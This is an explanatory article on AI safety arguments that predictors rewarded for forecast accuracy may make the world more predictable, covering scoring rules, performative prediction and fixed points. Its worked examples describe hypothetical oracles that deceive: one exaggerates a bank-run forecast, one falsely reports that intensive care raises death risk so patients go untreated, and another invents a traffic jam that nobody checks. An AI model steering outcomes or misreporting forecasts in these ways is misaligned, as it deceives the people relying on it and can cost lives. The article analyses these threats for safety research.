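# Predictability as an objective: why a highly predictable world may be bad for people

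## What predictability means and where the argument comes from

Many AI systems are trained or rewarded for accurate forecasts. Such a system, here called a predictor, can raise its score by forecasting better or, if its forecasts affect what happens, by making the world more predictable, meaning easier for it to forecast. Some AI safety researchers worry about what happens when a powerful system strongly pursues predictability. People are much of the reason the world is hard to forecast, so the most predictable worlds may contain few people, or people with little room to do anything unexpected.

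Most of the discussion concerns oracle AI, meaning an AI that only answers questions or makes forecasts and does not act on goals of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the reference page *Oracle AI*. Oracles look safer than AI systems that act freely, and the argument about predictability is a reason to doubt that they are safe enough. It has five steps:

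1. Someone rewards a system for accurate forecasts.
2. The system can affect the outcomes that it forecasts, if only through what people do after reading them.
3. Outcomes with low entropy (roughly, outcomes that are nearly certain in advance) earn better scores than uncertain ones, even when the forecaster is honest and well informed.
4. The outcomes with the lowest entropy may be ones with fewer people in them, or with people under tighter control.
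5. People are worse off in those outcomes.

It is possible to accept four of these steps and reject the other. Step 3 is close to pure mathematics, and few people dispute it. Much of the disagreement is about a question within step 2, whether a system that can affect outcomes will take that effect into account when choosing its forecasts. Step 4 contains a "may", so the conclusion can't be any firmer than that. Step 5 seems obvious if the people are dead, but less so if their lives are only regulated, since people also like some kinds of predictability, such as steady wages and trains that run on time. "Worse off" here means that people's lives go less well for them, on whatever theory of a good life one holds.

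### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. An event given a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, an event given one quarter has 2 bits, and an event given a probability of 1 has none.

Entropy is the average surprise for a forecaster whose probabilities are right. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it for a set of possible events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

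H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Shannon chose the formula partly for convenience, but also because it is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. The measure must change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely possibilities, and give the same total when one choice is broken into two successive choices.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the weighted average of the surprise from heads (0.15 bits) and tails (3.32 bits). Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain.

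Suppose a forecaster wrongly believes the biased coin is fair. The forecaster is then surprised by 1 bit per toss, and can cut that to an average of 0.47 bits by learning how the coin behaves. If the tosses are random, further study can't reduce the average any more, and the only way to lower it is to change the coin.

### Scores, and forecasts that change the outcome

Rewarding accuracy requires a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of someone who believes q and reports p. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if the inequality is strict whenever p ≠ q. For example, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to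 what happened, which is surprise with the sign reversed. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train large language models on a loss that is the negative of this score.

Another common rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. Lower scores are better. Evaluators use it to rank AI forecasters against people. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives October 2025 scores of 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.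 So the skilled predictors described in step 1 of the argument exist, but a leaderboard is not evidence that they steer the events they forecast.

The definition requires that the forecast cannot affect the outcome, but this condition often fails. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the US Federal Reserve predicting a recession. Businesses respond by building fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely, and Levmore thinks it is often hard to know which effect will be stronger. Both are examples of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts.

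A prediction that is accurate once its own effect is counted is called a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2

The second term is zero only when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the forecasts that come out exactly right. Their entropies are 0.47, 0.97 and 0.47 bits. The logarithmic score is therefore better at 10% and 90% than at 60%. The forecaster scores equally well at 10% and 90%, but the bank's depositors would prefer a 10% chance of a run.

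That comparison covers only the fixed points. The performatively optimal prediction is the one with the highest expected score once its effect on the world is counted, and it need not be a fixed point. A system that maximises its score may therefore both shift the outcome and misreport it.

Accuracy is a proxy objective, a measurable target that designers use in place of their real goal. They want forecasts that are useful to people, but they can measure how often forecasts match events. Ring and Orseau give an example in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, will learn to turn in circles. Goodhart's law describes the general tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once something optimises the proxy.

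### Predictable to whom, and about what

Calling a world predictable makes little sense without saying who is forecasting what, in how much detail and how far ahead.

Entropy depends on what is being forecast, even when the underlying process is the same. The full sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has 100 bits of entropy. Whether the number of heads will fall between 40 and 60 has only about 0.22 bits, because it will do so more than 96% of the time. Entropy also depends on the time span, since the entropies of independent events add up. One toss of a coin that lands on the same side 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and ten tosses have 4.7.

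Uncertainty depends on what the observer knows. Shannon showed that knowing one thing never increases the average uncertainty about another, and reduces it unless the two are independent. Someone who has seen the coin has no uncertainty left, while someone who hasn't still has a full bit. This complicates claims about how predictable real events are. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses prediction markets on cinema takings, which achieved a 6% improvement over a model that already used the number of screens and the volume of Google searches. Those two facts remove much of the uncertainty left by the crudest model, which assumes that every film earns the average of $8.1 million.

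This matters for step 4 because an empty planet would not obviously help a predictor that must forecast only next month's wheat price, but it might help one that must forecast everything a camera will see for decades. Whether the argument holds therefore depends partly on what the designers ask the predictor to forecast.

The word "predictable" also covers three different things that are easy to run together:

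- an AI that people can predict, as when engineers know from testing what a system will do
- a world that the AI can predict, which is what the five steps are about
- a life that the person living it can predict, as when a tenant knows that next year's rent will be the same.

Safety engineers generally want AI to be predictable, and most people want some predictability in their own lives, but neither is a reason to want a world that an AI can predict. If a system assigned every resident of a city a place to be each hour from a secret list, and enforced the list, it could predict their movements almost perfectly, while the residents would be unable to predict the system or their own afternoons. Conversely, a woman with savings and a secure job can foresee her next year clearly enough to risk changing careers or moving abroad, which may make her harder for an outside forecaster to predict.

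In this argument, low entropy means low uncertainty about the answers to the predictor's questions. A world can have low entropy in this sense without being orderly in the physicist's sense, which might perhaps mean being full of stars and living things. The two senses are easy to confuse because they share a name and, as Shannon noted, a formula of the same form. In statistical mechanics, the probabilities in that formula are those of a system being in each of its possible microscopic states. Heat death, the hypothetical far future in which the universe has run down to a uniform state and no energy is left to do work, shows the difference. Its physical entropy is close to the maximum, and the exact position of each particle is about as uncertain as it can be. But a predictor that answers questions about visible events would do extremely well there, because nothing would visibly change.

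### How the argument developed

The parts of the argument appeared separately, over roughly a decade. In 2011 Ring and Orseau described a "prediction-seeking agent", which gains one unit of utility each time it correctly predicts its next input. They also gave it a "delusion box", a device that let it rewrite its own inputs. They argued that the agent, once convinced that the box existed, would program it to produce a predictable sequence, blocking its own view of the real world. This is an early form of step 3, except that the agent deceives only itself and leaves the outside world unchanged.

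A cruder and more alarming version appears in a comment thread under a 2012 essay on the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The thread, *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape from the box?*, describes an AI that must state a person's medical condition. It can do so with 90% reliability, but could reach 100% if it could get out and kill the person. Other commenters immediately raised what is still the main objection, that a system which only predicts does not search for ways to make its predictions come true.

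A central point of *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) is that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, with investors and customers reacting to each published forecast. A company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6, a forecast of 6 would produce a profit of 7.8, but a forecast of 10.5 would come true. Their work supports step 2 but is much less relevant to step 3, because the danger they modelled was an oracle that gets its highest reward for escaping, and they assumed that reward at the outset.

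*Predictors as Agents* (2019) introduced the preference for easy outcomes. It argued that a powerful predictor would have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from and would pick the one on which it scored best. Its extreme example was a speech that causes listeners to repeat it and then kill themselves, or to behave in some other very predictable way. The author has since withdrawn the argument, reasoning that ordinary training would not select such forecasts. In October 2019 the researcher Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a prediction machine whose forecasts shape events, as part of the sequence *Partial Agency* (2019). John_Maxwell replied on 17 October with *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019). In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction and gave it a general mathematical treatment in machine learning.

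Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Caspar Oesterheld put the whole argument together in 2022. They wrote that an AI that optimised the world for predictability would be dangerous, because the most predictable worlds have low entropy, and humans in those worlds are more likely to be dead or under the control of a misaligned AI. They proved theorems about scoring yes-or-no forecasts, which bear on step 3, but they did not prove the claim about humans. Hudson and Treutlein argued briefly for that claim in another post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, writing that life is "fairly chaotic", so a world that is easy to predict may be one without free humans. Hudson repeated the point in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), writing that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one" and citing Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

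## Why a score for accuracy rewards outcomes that are easy to predict

Step 3 of the argument is that low-entropy outcomes get better scores than uncertain ones, even when the forecaster is honest and knows the exact odds. The proof takes a few lines for the logarithmic score, but other scoring rules need a more general theorem. Some of those rules favour one particular outcome rather than low entropy, so the step needs a slight qualification.

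### What an honest forecaster can expect

Suppose a question has several possible answers with true probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and an honest forecaster reports exactly those numbers. With probability q₁ the first answer is right and the score is log q₁, with probability q₂ the score is log q₂, and so on. The expected score is therefore

q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … = −H(q)

This is Shannon's formula for entropy with the sign reversed. In an election where three candidates have chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, even the best possible forecaster can expect a score of only −1.5 bits. If one candidate drops out and the other two have equal chances, the expected score rises to −1 bit. If only one candidate remains, it is 0, the highest possible score.

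A forecaster who reports different numbers, p₁, p₂ and so on, expects

−H(q) − D(q, p), where D(q, p) = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log(q₂/p₂) + …

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount by which misreporting lowers the expected score. It is never negative, because log x is at most (x − 1)/ln 2 for every positive x. Applying this to each ratio p₁/q₁, p₂/q₂ and so on shows that −D is at most (Σpᵢ − Σqᵢ)/ln 2. Both sums are 1, so this bound is zero. D equals zero only if the report is exactly right.

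So a forecaster loses points for its own errors (D) and for the uncertainty of the outcome (H). As with the biased coin, once the forecaster has learned everything it can, H falls only if the outcome becomes more certain.

If the forecast can't affect the outcome, H is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the forecaster can do better only by reducing D, which reaches zero when the report is truthful. This is why proper scoring rules work. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces the condition that forecasts don't affect outcomes to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who listed it among his assumptions. When the forecast does affect the outcome, q depends on p, so changing the report changes both D and H. The forecaster may then score better with a report that makes D slightly larger but H much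 smaller.

The Brier score splits in the same way. For a yes-or-no question with true probability q and forecast p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a 90% chance and zero for a certainty.

Weather forecasting has a harmless version of this problem. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that average scores from different places or seasons reflect both the forecaster's performance and how predictable the weather is. In a desert town where it rains one day in fifty, someone who says "2%" every morning can expect −0.14 bits a day. An excellent meteorologist will score much worse in a place where the best possible forecast is often 50%. To correct for this, meteorologists use skill scores, which compare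 a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast with the improvement a perfect forecast would bring. But Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper rule, so correcting for easy questions can again give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs.

### Why another rule does not remove the problem

No strictly proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the same expected score on easy and hard questions. This follows from a theorem about the shape of the expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy found a version for questions with finitely many answers, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterisation for general questions.

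G(q) is the score that an honest forecaster expects when the true probabilities are q. Leaving aside some technical conditions about infinite scores, the theorem is that every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G, meaning that between any two points on its graph, the curve lies below the straight line joining them. Conversely, every strictly convex G gives a strictly proper rule, whose scores can be read off from the lines that touch the curve from below.

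On a yes-or-no question, a fixed report, such as 30%, earns one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Its expected score is a weighted average of the two, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the true probability. Each possible report has its own line, and an honest forecaster is always on the highest one. The forecaster's expected score therefore follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards. Under a strictly proper rule, the edge has no straight stretches because each report is best at just one true probability.

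A curve like this can't be level over any interval. If it were level from 0 to 1, any line touching it from below between its ends would lie along it. Every report between 0 and 1 would then get the same expected score whatever the truth was, and forecasters would have no reason to be honest. The curvature that rewards honesty also makes the expected score higher for some true probabilities than for others. This holds for rules that score one forecast against one outcome, but it may not hold for schemes that use more information.

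### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Two points on a strictly convex curve can have the same height, so the theorem does not determine which outcomes score higher. To find out, we can assume for now that the forecaster only makes forecasts that come true, in the sense of being fixed points, and that it has several to choose from.

Once a forecaster has reported a probability p for an event, it has a stake in whether the event occurs. The stake is its score if the event occurs minus its score if the event doesn't. Under the log score, a forecaster that has reported 60% scores −0.74 bits if the event occurs and −1.32 bits if it doesn't, so its stake is 0.58 bits.

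Suppose the stake at some fixed point p is zero or positive, and compare p with any higher fixed point p′. We can split the move from p to p′ into two steps. First, the true probability rises to p′ while the report stays at p. The expected score does not fall, because the event is now more likely and the forecaster scores at least as well when it occurs as when it does not. Then the report changes from p to p′. The expected score rises, because p′ is now the true probability and a strictly proper rule gives the true probability the best expected score. So every higher fixed point has a higher expected score than p. If the stake is zero or negative, the same reasoning applies to every lower fixed point.

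Suppose an outcome has a 60% probability and a forecaster predicts it at 60%. The expected log score is −0.97 bits. If the outcome's probability rises to 90% but the forecast stays at 60%, the expected score rises to −0.80 bits. If the forecast also rises to 90%, the expected score rises to −0.47 bits.

The fixed point with the best score is therefore always the one with the highest or lowest probability, as Oesterheld and colleagues also note. If accurate forecasts are available at 20%, 45% and 70%, a forecaster will never choose 45%, whichever strictly proper scoring rule its designers use.

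Most common rules, including the log and Brier scores, are also symmetric, which means that swapping the labels "yes" and "no" doesn't change the score. An honest forecaster therefore expects the same score at 10% as at 90%. With the previous result, this means that a fixed point further from 50% always has a higher expected score than a nearer one. For a yes-or-no question, a probability further from 50% has lower entropy, so the forecaster always expects the highest score at the fixed point with the lowest entropy.

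For questions with more than two answers, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point which is a weighted average of other fixed points always scores worse than at least one of them, so accuracy scores still favour extremes. But symmetric rules can differ on which extreme scores best. For example, one outcome might be split evenly between two of four possibilities, while another has chances of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Only the log score ranks outcomes exactly by Shannon entropy, so it is better for the first, which has an entropy of 1 bit, than for the second, which has 1.36. The Brier score is slightly better for the second because it depends on the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.50 for the first and 0.52 for the second.

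### Rules that favour one outcome

Asymmetric rules matter more to the argument, because under some of them the forecaster does not gain from low entropy as such. One such rule is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 point whenever the event does not happen. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so it gives the forecaster no reason to lie when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery note that a strictly proper rule remains strictly proper when such a bonus is added.

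If the true probability is q, an honest forecaster now expects a bonus of 1 − q and a penalty of q(1 − q), which leaves (1 − q)². This falls as q rises, so the forecaster always does best at the fixed point where the event is least likely. Under the log score, a forecaster choosing between a 40% and a 99% chance of disaster does better with 99%, because the entropy there is 0.08 bits rather than 0.97. Under the rule with the bonus, the forecaster scores 0.36 at 40% and 0.0001 at 99%. If the designer attaches the bonus to the event happening instead, the expected score is q², and the forecaster does best by making the event as likely as possible.

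Every strictly proper scoring rule rewards some kind of extreme, but the rule determines which kind, so it isn't quite true that every proper rule rewards predictability. A designer who knows that bank runs are bad can choose a rule under which the forecaster gains from preventing them. But someone must then decide in advance which answer to each question is the good one, which is easy for bank runs and much harder for the price of wheat or the next frame of a video. The rule also gives the system an incentive to favor particular outcomes, which an oracle was meant not to have. And a designer who picks an asymmetric rule without considering the forecaster's influence on events could build in a preference for the worse outcome. There are other reasons to use asymmetric rules, since Gneiting and Raftery cite the argument that symmetric ones do not always reward forecasting skill properly.

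The symmetric case is probably more relevant to systems in use today. Developers train language models with the log score, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next and adds no bonus for any particular continuation.

### The bank run in full

In the newspaper example, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same log score. An AI that can announce any number gets a better score by exaggerating than by announcing either of them. The true chances below come from the same formula for how readers react.

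| Announced chance of a run | True chance of a run | Expected log score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.435 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.469 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.971 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.469 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.364 |

The AI scores best by announcing a probability of about 97% that a run will happen. This forecast is wrong, since a run then happens about 94% of the time, and the error worsens its score by 0.03 bits. But the alarming forecast also frightens more depositors into withdrawing, which lowers the entropy of the outcome from 0.47 to 0.34 bits and more than offsets the error. The best announcement at the low end, 5.5%, scores worse.

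The AI therefore breaks the tie between survival and failure in favour of failure, because readers react more strongly at the dangerous end and exaggeration has more effect there. Near 90%, each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance of a run by 0.64 points, while near 10%, each point taken off lowers it by only 0.40. If readers had reacted more strongly near 10% instead, the AI would have chosen the safe end, but the score would still not have reflected anyone's welfare.

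Changing the scoring rule changes which forecast earns the AI the best score. Under the plain Brier score, the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, although the true chance is then 94.6%. With the 1-point bonus for no run, it does best by announcing a chance of about 2%, although the true chance is then about 8%.

### Why the best forecast is usually inaccurate

A trader who can move the market faces the same incentive as the AI. Suppose she has bought 100 contracts that each pay $1 if a certain event happens, at various prices up to 70 cents, and the true chance is now 70%. An honest trader would stop there. But suppose other people watch what she buys, and buying one more contract at 71 cents would raise the true chance to 70.5%. She would expect to lose half a cent on the new contract, but each of the 100 she already holds would gain half a cent in expected value. So she buys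 it, and the price she is willing to pay no longer reflects what she believes. Similarly, a forecaster who has announced a 90% chance has an incentive to make the event happen, because her log score will be 3.17 bits better if it does than if it doesn't.

The same reasoning explains why a little exaggeration nearly always improves the score. Suppose forecasts are judged by the Brier score, 70% is the only accurate forecast, and moving the forecast by one point moves the true chance by a quarter of a point. If the forecaster says 71%, the true chance becomes 70.25%. The forecast is off by 0.75 points, which adds only 0.00006 to the expected penalty when squared. The variance of the outcome falls by 0.001, about 18 times as much. Each further point of exaggeration adds more to the squared error, and beyond a forecast of 80%, when the true chance is 72.5%, the added error outweighs the fall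 in variance. The expected penalty at 80% is 0.205, compared with 0.210 for the honest forecast.

In symbols, if f(p) is the true probability after a report of p, the expected score changes with p at the rate

G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × (the stake at p)

At an accurate forecast, f(p) = p, so the first term is zero. The forecaster gains by moving away from that forecast unless the second term is also zero. That happens only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome at that point, or if the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. Under a symmetric rule, the forecaster has no stake only at 50%.

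Both would be coincidences, and Theorem 2 of Oesterheld and colleagues makes that precise. They take any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper rule and draw the response f at random from a family of smooth functions, under conditions that keep the draw from favouring any exact value or slope. With probability 1, no forecast strictly between the extremes is both accurate and the best available. The result holds for any finite number of outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) similarly finds, in a narrower model, that honest reporting is never even locally the best choice except at 50%, even if the forecaster faces a penalty, of any size, when someone discovers the misreport.

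The theorem leaves out forecasts of complete certainty. This exception is important because if a forecaster can make something happen by announcing that it is certain, the forecast earns a perfect score. Inaccurate forecasts are a sign that the forecaster has only partial control over the outcome. A forecaster with complete control would have a flawless record, so accurate forecasts are not evidence that it has no influence on what happens.

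A forecaster can also steer people even when every forecast they can check is accurate. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster scored on its traffic predictions. Jams on Route A are hard to predict, so the forecaster falsely announces a terrible jam there. Everyone takes Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and the forecaster scores well by forecasting it honestly. The false announcement doesn't lower the forecaster's score, because no one drives on Route A to test it.

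Their numerical example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, has the same structure. A hospital asks for forecasts of the success rates of two treatments and uses the one with the higher forecast. The true rates are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital uses the better treatment, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the hospital uses the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The forecast for the treatment used is exactly right, but half as many patients recover.

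Boeken and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. They consider forecasts of what would happen under each possible action, where the forecast influences which action people take but not what follows from it. They construct a case in which an honest forecast leads people to an action with less predictable results than the one they would take after a dishonest forecast. In such cases, a scoring rule that gives honest forecasters higher scores for some outcomes than for others can't guarantee honesty unless its designers know more about how people will respond.

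### How large the errors are in simulations

These theorems show that the incentive exists, but not that it is large. Oesterheld and colleagues examined its size in two sets of simulations, mainly using the Brier score.

In the first set, the question had two possible answers and the true probability changed linearly with the forecast, as in the 70% example above. The slope of the line measures the forecaster's influence. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest possible error, wherever the accurate forecast lies, is half the slope under the Brier score and about 0.22 times the slope under the log score. At a slope of 0.25, that is 12.5 percentage points for the Brier score and about 5.6 for the log score. So a forecaster with little influence has little to gain by lying. If a 100-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by only one point, the error under the Brier score is at most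 half a percentage point.

At higher slopes the errors shrink again because the outcome follows the forecast closely, so the forecaster can pick almost any probability and still be nearly right. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where the only accurate forecast is 80%. Below that point, the true probability is 2.4% plus 0.97 times the forecast. Under the log score, the best forecast is about 0.5%, and the event then happens about 3% of the time. By forecasting 0.5% instead of 80%, the forecaster makes a likely event rare and improves its expected score from −0.72 to −0.23 bits. Someone checking only for accuracy would see little wrong, since the forecast is off by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Even when the only accurate forecast has acceptable consequences, people aren't protected, because the forecaster may not choose it.

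The second set of simulations used 1,000 worlds, each with five possible outcomes and five randomly generated probability distributions, one for each outcome. A forecast that put all its weight on one outcome produced that outcome's distribution, and a forecast that spread its weight produced a mixture of the distributions with the same weights. The researchers searched each world for the forecast with the best expected score, but gave up on 52 worlds where the search took more than two minutes.

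In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, which is about the error produced by shifting 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The best forecast was further from the fixed point, at 0.152 on average. Errors tended to be larger where the forecaster had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and where the accurate forecast was more lopsided (0.41). The second correlation makes sense because a forecaster has more at stake when the outcomes are far from equally likely.

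These numbers describe ideal score-maximisers in invented worlds and are not estimates for real systems. The forecasters in the second set were also unusually powerful. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, which means that the true probabilities moved more than half as far as the forecast did in the most responsive direction. Few published forecasts have that much effect. The simulations are better evidence that the incentive normally leads to misreporting, and not only in contrived examples.

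### What the mathematics assumes

Most importantly, the results assume that the forecaster considers how its report will affect the world when choosing what to report. It compares the scores it would get after announcing 60% and after announcing 97%, given how depositors would react to each. A forecaster that treats the chance of a run as fixed and only tries to match it would stay at 60%, and ordinary training may well produce forecasters of that kind. The theorems don't show that a real AI system would make this comparison.

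They also assume that the forecaster knows how people will respond, while the designer does not. This assumption is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster that is unsure of the response can average over the possibilities, and the same results apply to the average. The forecaster may then steer less effectively, but it still has an incentive to steer.

The theorems and simulations cover only a single forecast, scored once. A system that tries to maximise its total score over many forecasts could gain more from making outcomes predictable, because it might accept a poor score today if that made thousands of later questions easier. That case is closer to what people worry about with powerful systems.

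Finally, the scoring rule ranks outcomes, but the forecaster can choose only among those its forecasts can bring about. If readers ignore the newspaper, the AI can only tell the truth. If they respond to it, the AI gains by making a run on that one bank easier to forecast. It gains nothing by making the rest of the depositors' lives more predictable, unless that helps it forecast the run.

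## Why the easiest worlds to predict may hold fewer people, or people under control

Step 4 of the argument concerns predictors that are asked much broader questions than whether one bank will suffer a run, such as what a whole population will do over many years. People may cause so much of the uncertainty in the answers that the most predictable outcomes have fewer people, or people under tighter control. Nobody has proved this, and the AI safety researchers who rely on it discuss it in only a sentence or two. Most of the relevant evidence comes from economics and game theory.

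### Dead humans and the Predict-O-Matic

Hudson's remark that a dead human is more predictable than a live one comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to use language models safely as predictors. They consider a model that accounts for its own effect on the world. Its best prediction is one that leads to a situation that very little could disrupt, so it may end up predicting "highly stable worlds". They add that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, and give the example that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". They don't argue for the claim further.

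Hudson gives a more concrete case. Patients in an intensive care unit have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor reports these risks accurately, the unit gives the care, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.72 bits. If it falsely reports that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit withholds the care, and the predictor gets a higher expected score, −0.47 bits, for correctly forecasting a 90% death rate.

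Death is the more predictable outcome in this case only because the outcome of treatment is quite uncertain. If extra care cut the risk to 5%, an honest predictor could expect a score of −0.29 bits and would do best by getting the patients treated. Dead people are easier to predict mainly because a patient who recovers goes on to do things that the predictor may have to forecast.

Abram Demski's story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built to make accurate forecasts, makes the worry more vivid. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the main passages. The narrator realises that stocks will rise if the machine predicts it, and that many people will base their votes on its predictions. The narrator then keeps thinking of the line in George Orwell's *1984* about a boot stamping on a human face forever. In this case the reason would be predictability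 rather than politics or spite, because "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". In another passage the narrator is part of the machine, a cluster of connections that plans strategically and survives training because its forecasts are useful.

The person under the boot is still alive, so the story is about control, which Hudson and Treutlein also mention alongside death.

### Why people are hard to predict

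People know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. *Studying Social Inequality with Data Science*, a set of course slides, cites research by Lundberg and colleagues (2024) in which even the best algorithms did not predict very accurately how people's lives turned out. The researchers also interviewed 73 people in 40 families about a young person's life from birth to about 18. This research is good evidence that the available data left out a lot, but a predictor based on closer observation of people might do much better.

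People also react to forecasts. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) contrasts the social world with astronomy, where a prediction only describes regularities in nature. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can lead people to act in ways that make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with proofs that some forecasts remain correct on average even after people react to them.

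Suppose the regulars at a bar all stay at home if the published chance of a full house is 50% or more, and all turn up if it is lower. Any published number will be badly wrong. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%, the bar will fill on about half the nights, and forecasts of "about 50%" will be right on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average in this way, even if people's reactions jump abruptly from one forecast to the next. But he shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens.

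The regulars in this example don't behave randomly. Once the forecaster has picked 49%, it can predict that the bar will be full, but publishing that prediction would make it false. Its log score therefore stays at about −1 bit a night, as if the regulars were tossing coins. A forecaster that could stop them from reacting, or make them react differently, could score much better.

People may make the world even harder to predict when they forecast each other. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* describes a model in which agents compete for a resource and act on their predictions. Even a little foresight made the group unlikely to settle into a stable pattern. A few predictors did well among many simpler agents, but among many predictors, those with more foresight got less of the resource. The researchers expect similar instability wherever strongly connected predictors have conflicting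 interests, although they tested only one simple model.

### Contests that reward unpredictability

In some situations people gain directly from being hard to predict. In the game of matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. Player A wins a dollar from player B if the coins match and loses a dollar to B if they don't. If A chooses heads 60% of the time and B notices, B will always choose tails and win an average of 20 cents a round. A can prevent this only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

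In that game, each player can still predict the odds of the other's moves, though not the move itself. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that players may be unable to predict even the odds when they don't know what the others want. They replace the dollar with four prizes, one for each combination of moves: an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a Coke and a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

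Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days and seems due to play tails. A predicts tails and so plays tails. But if B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Any prediction that leads a player to a definite move fails in this way, so both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

A rational player, however, chooses at random only when both moves are equally attractive. If B thinks A will play heads with a probability of 12.7%, B will choose at random only if B's preferences among the four prizes make both moves equally attractive at exactly that probability. B can have made only a finite number of different predictions by any given day, while tastes vary continuously, so the probability of such a coincidence is zero. Therefore, on every day at least one player is predicting badly.

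That reasoning covers players who think only about today's prize. The theorem extends it to players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn from past moves. The theorem applies to two-player games that are almost zero-sum, where the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs and randomize over all their available moves in every equilibrium. According to the published abstract, predictions go substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which is a weaker claim than the manuscript's "almost every time period".

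The theorem applies to the players, and a spectator may be able to predict better than they can. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behavior can look quite regular from outside. In the simple version of the game, a player who isn't indifferent always makes a definite move, so a spectator who knew both players' tastes and ways of reasoning could predict every move. A powerful predictor might be in the spectator's position. It would lose that advantage if people could see its forecasts and had a reason to defy them, because it would then be one of the players.

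### How much entropy control removes

If 100 people each choose once, independently, between two equally likely options, a predictor that must forecast every choice faces 100 bits of entropy. The table shows how various changes affect that total.

| Change | Total entropy, in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Half the people leave | 50 |
| Each person follows a known schedule 90% of the time | 47 |
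| Each person follows a known schedule 99% of the time | 8 |
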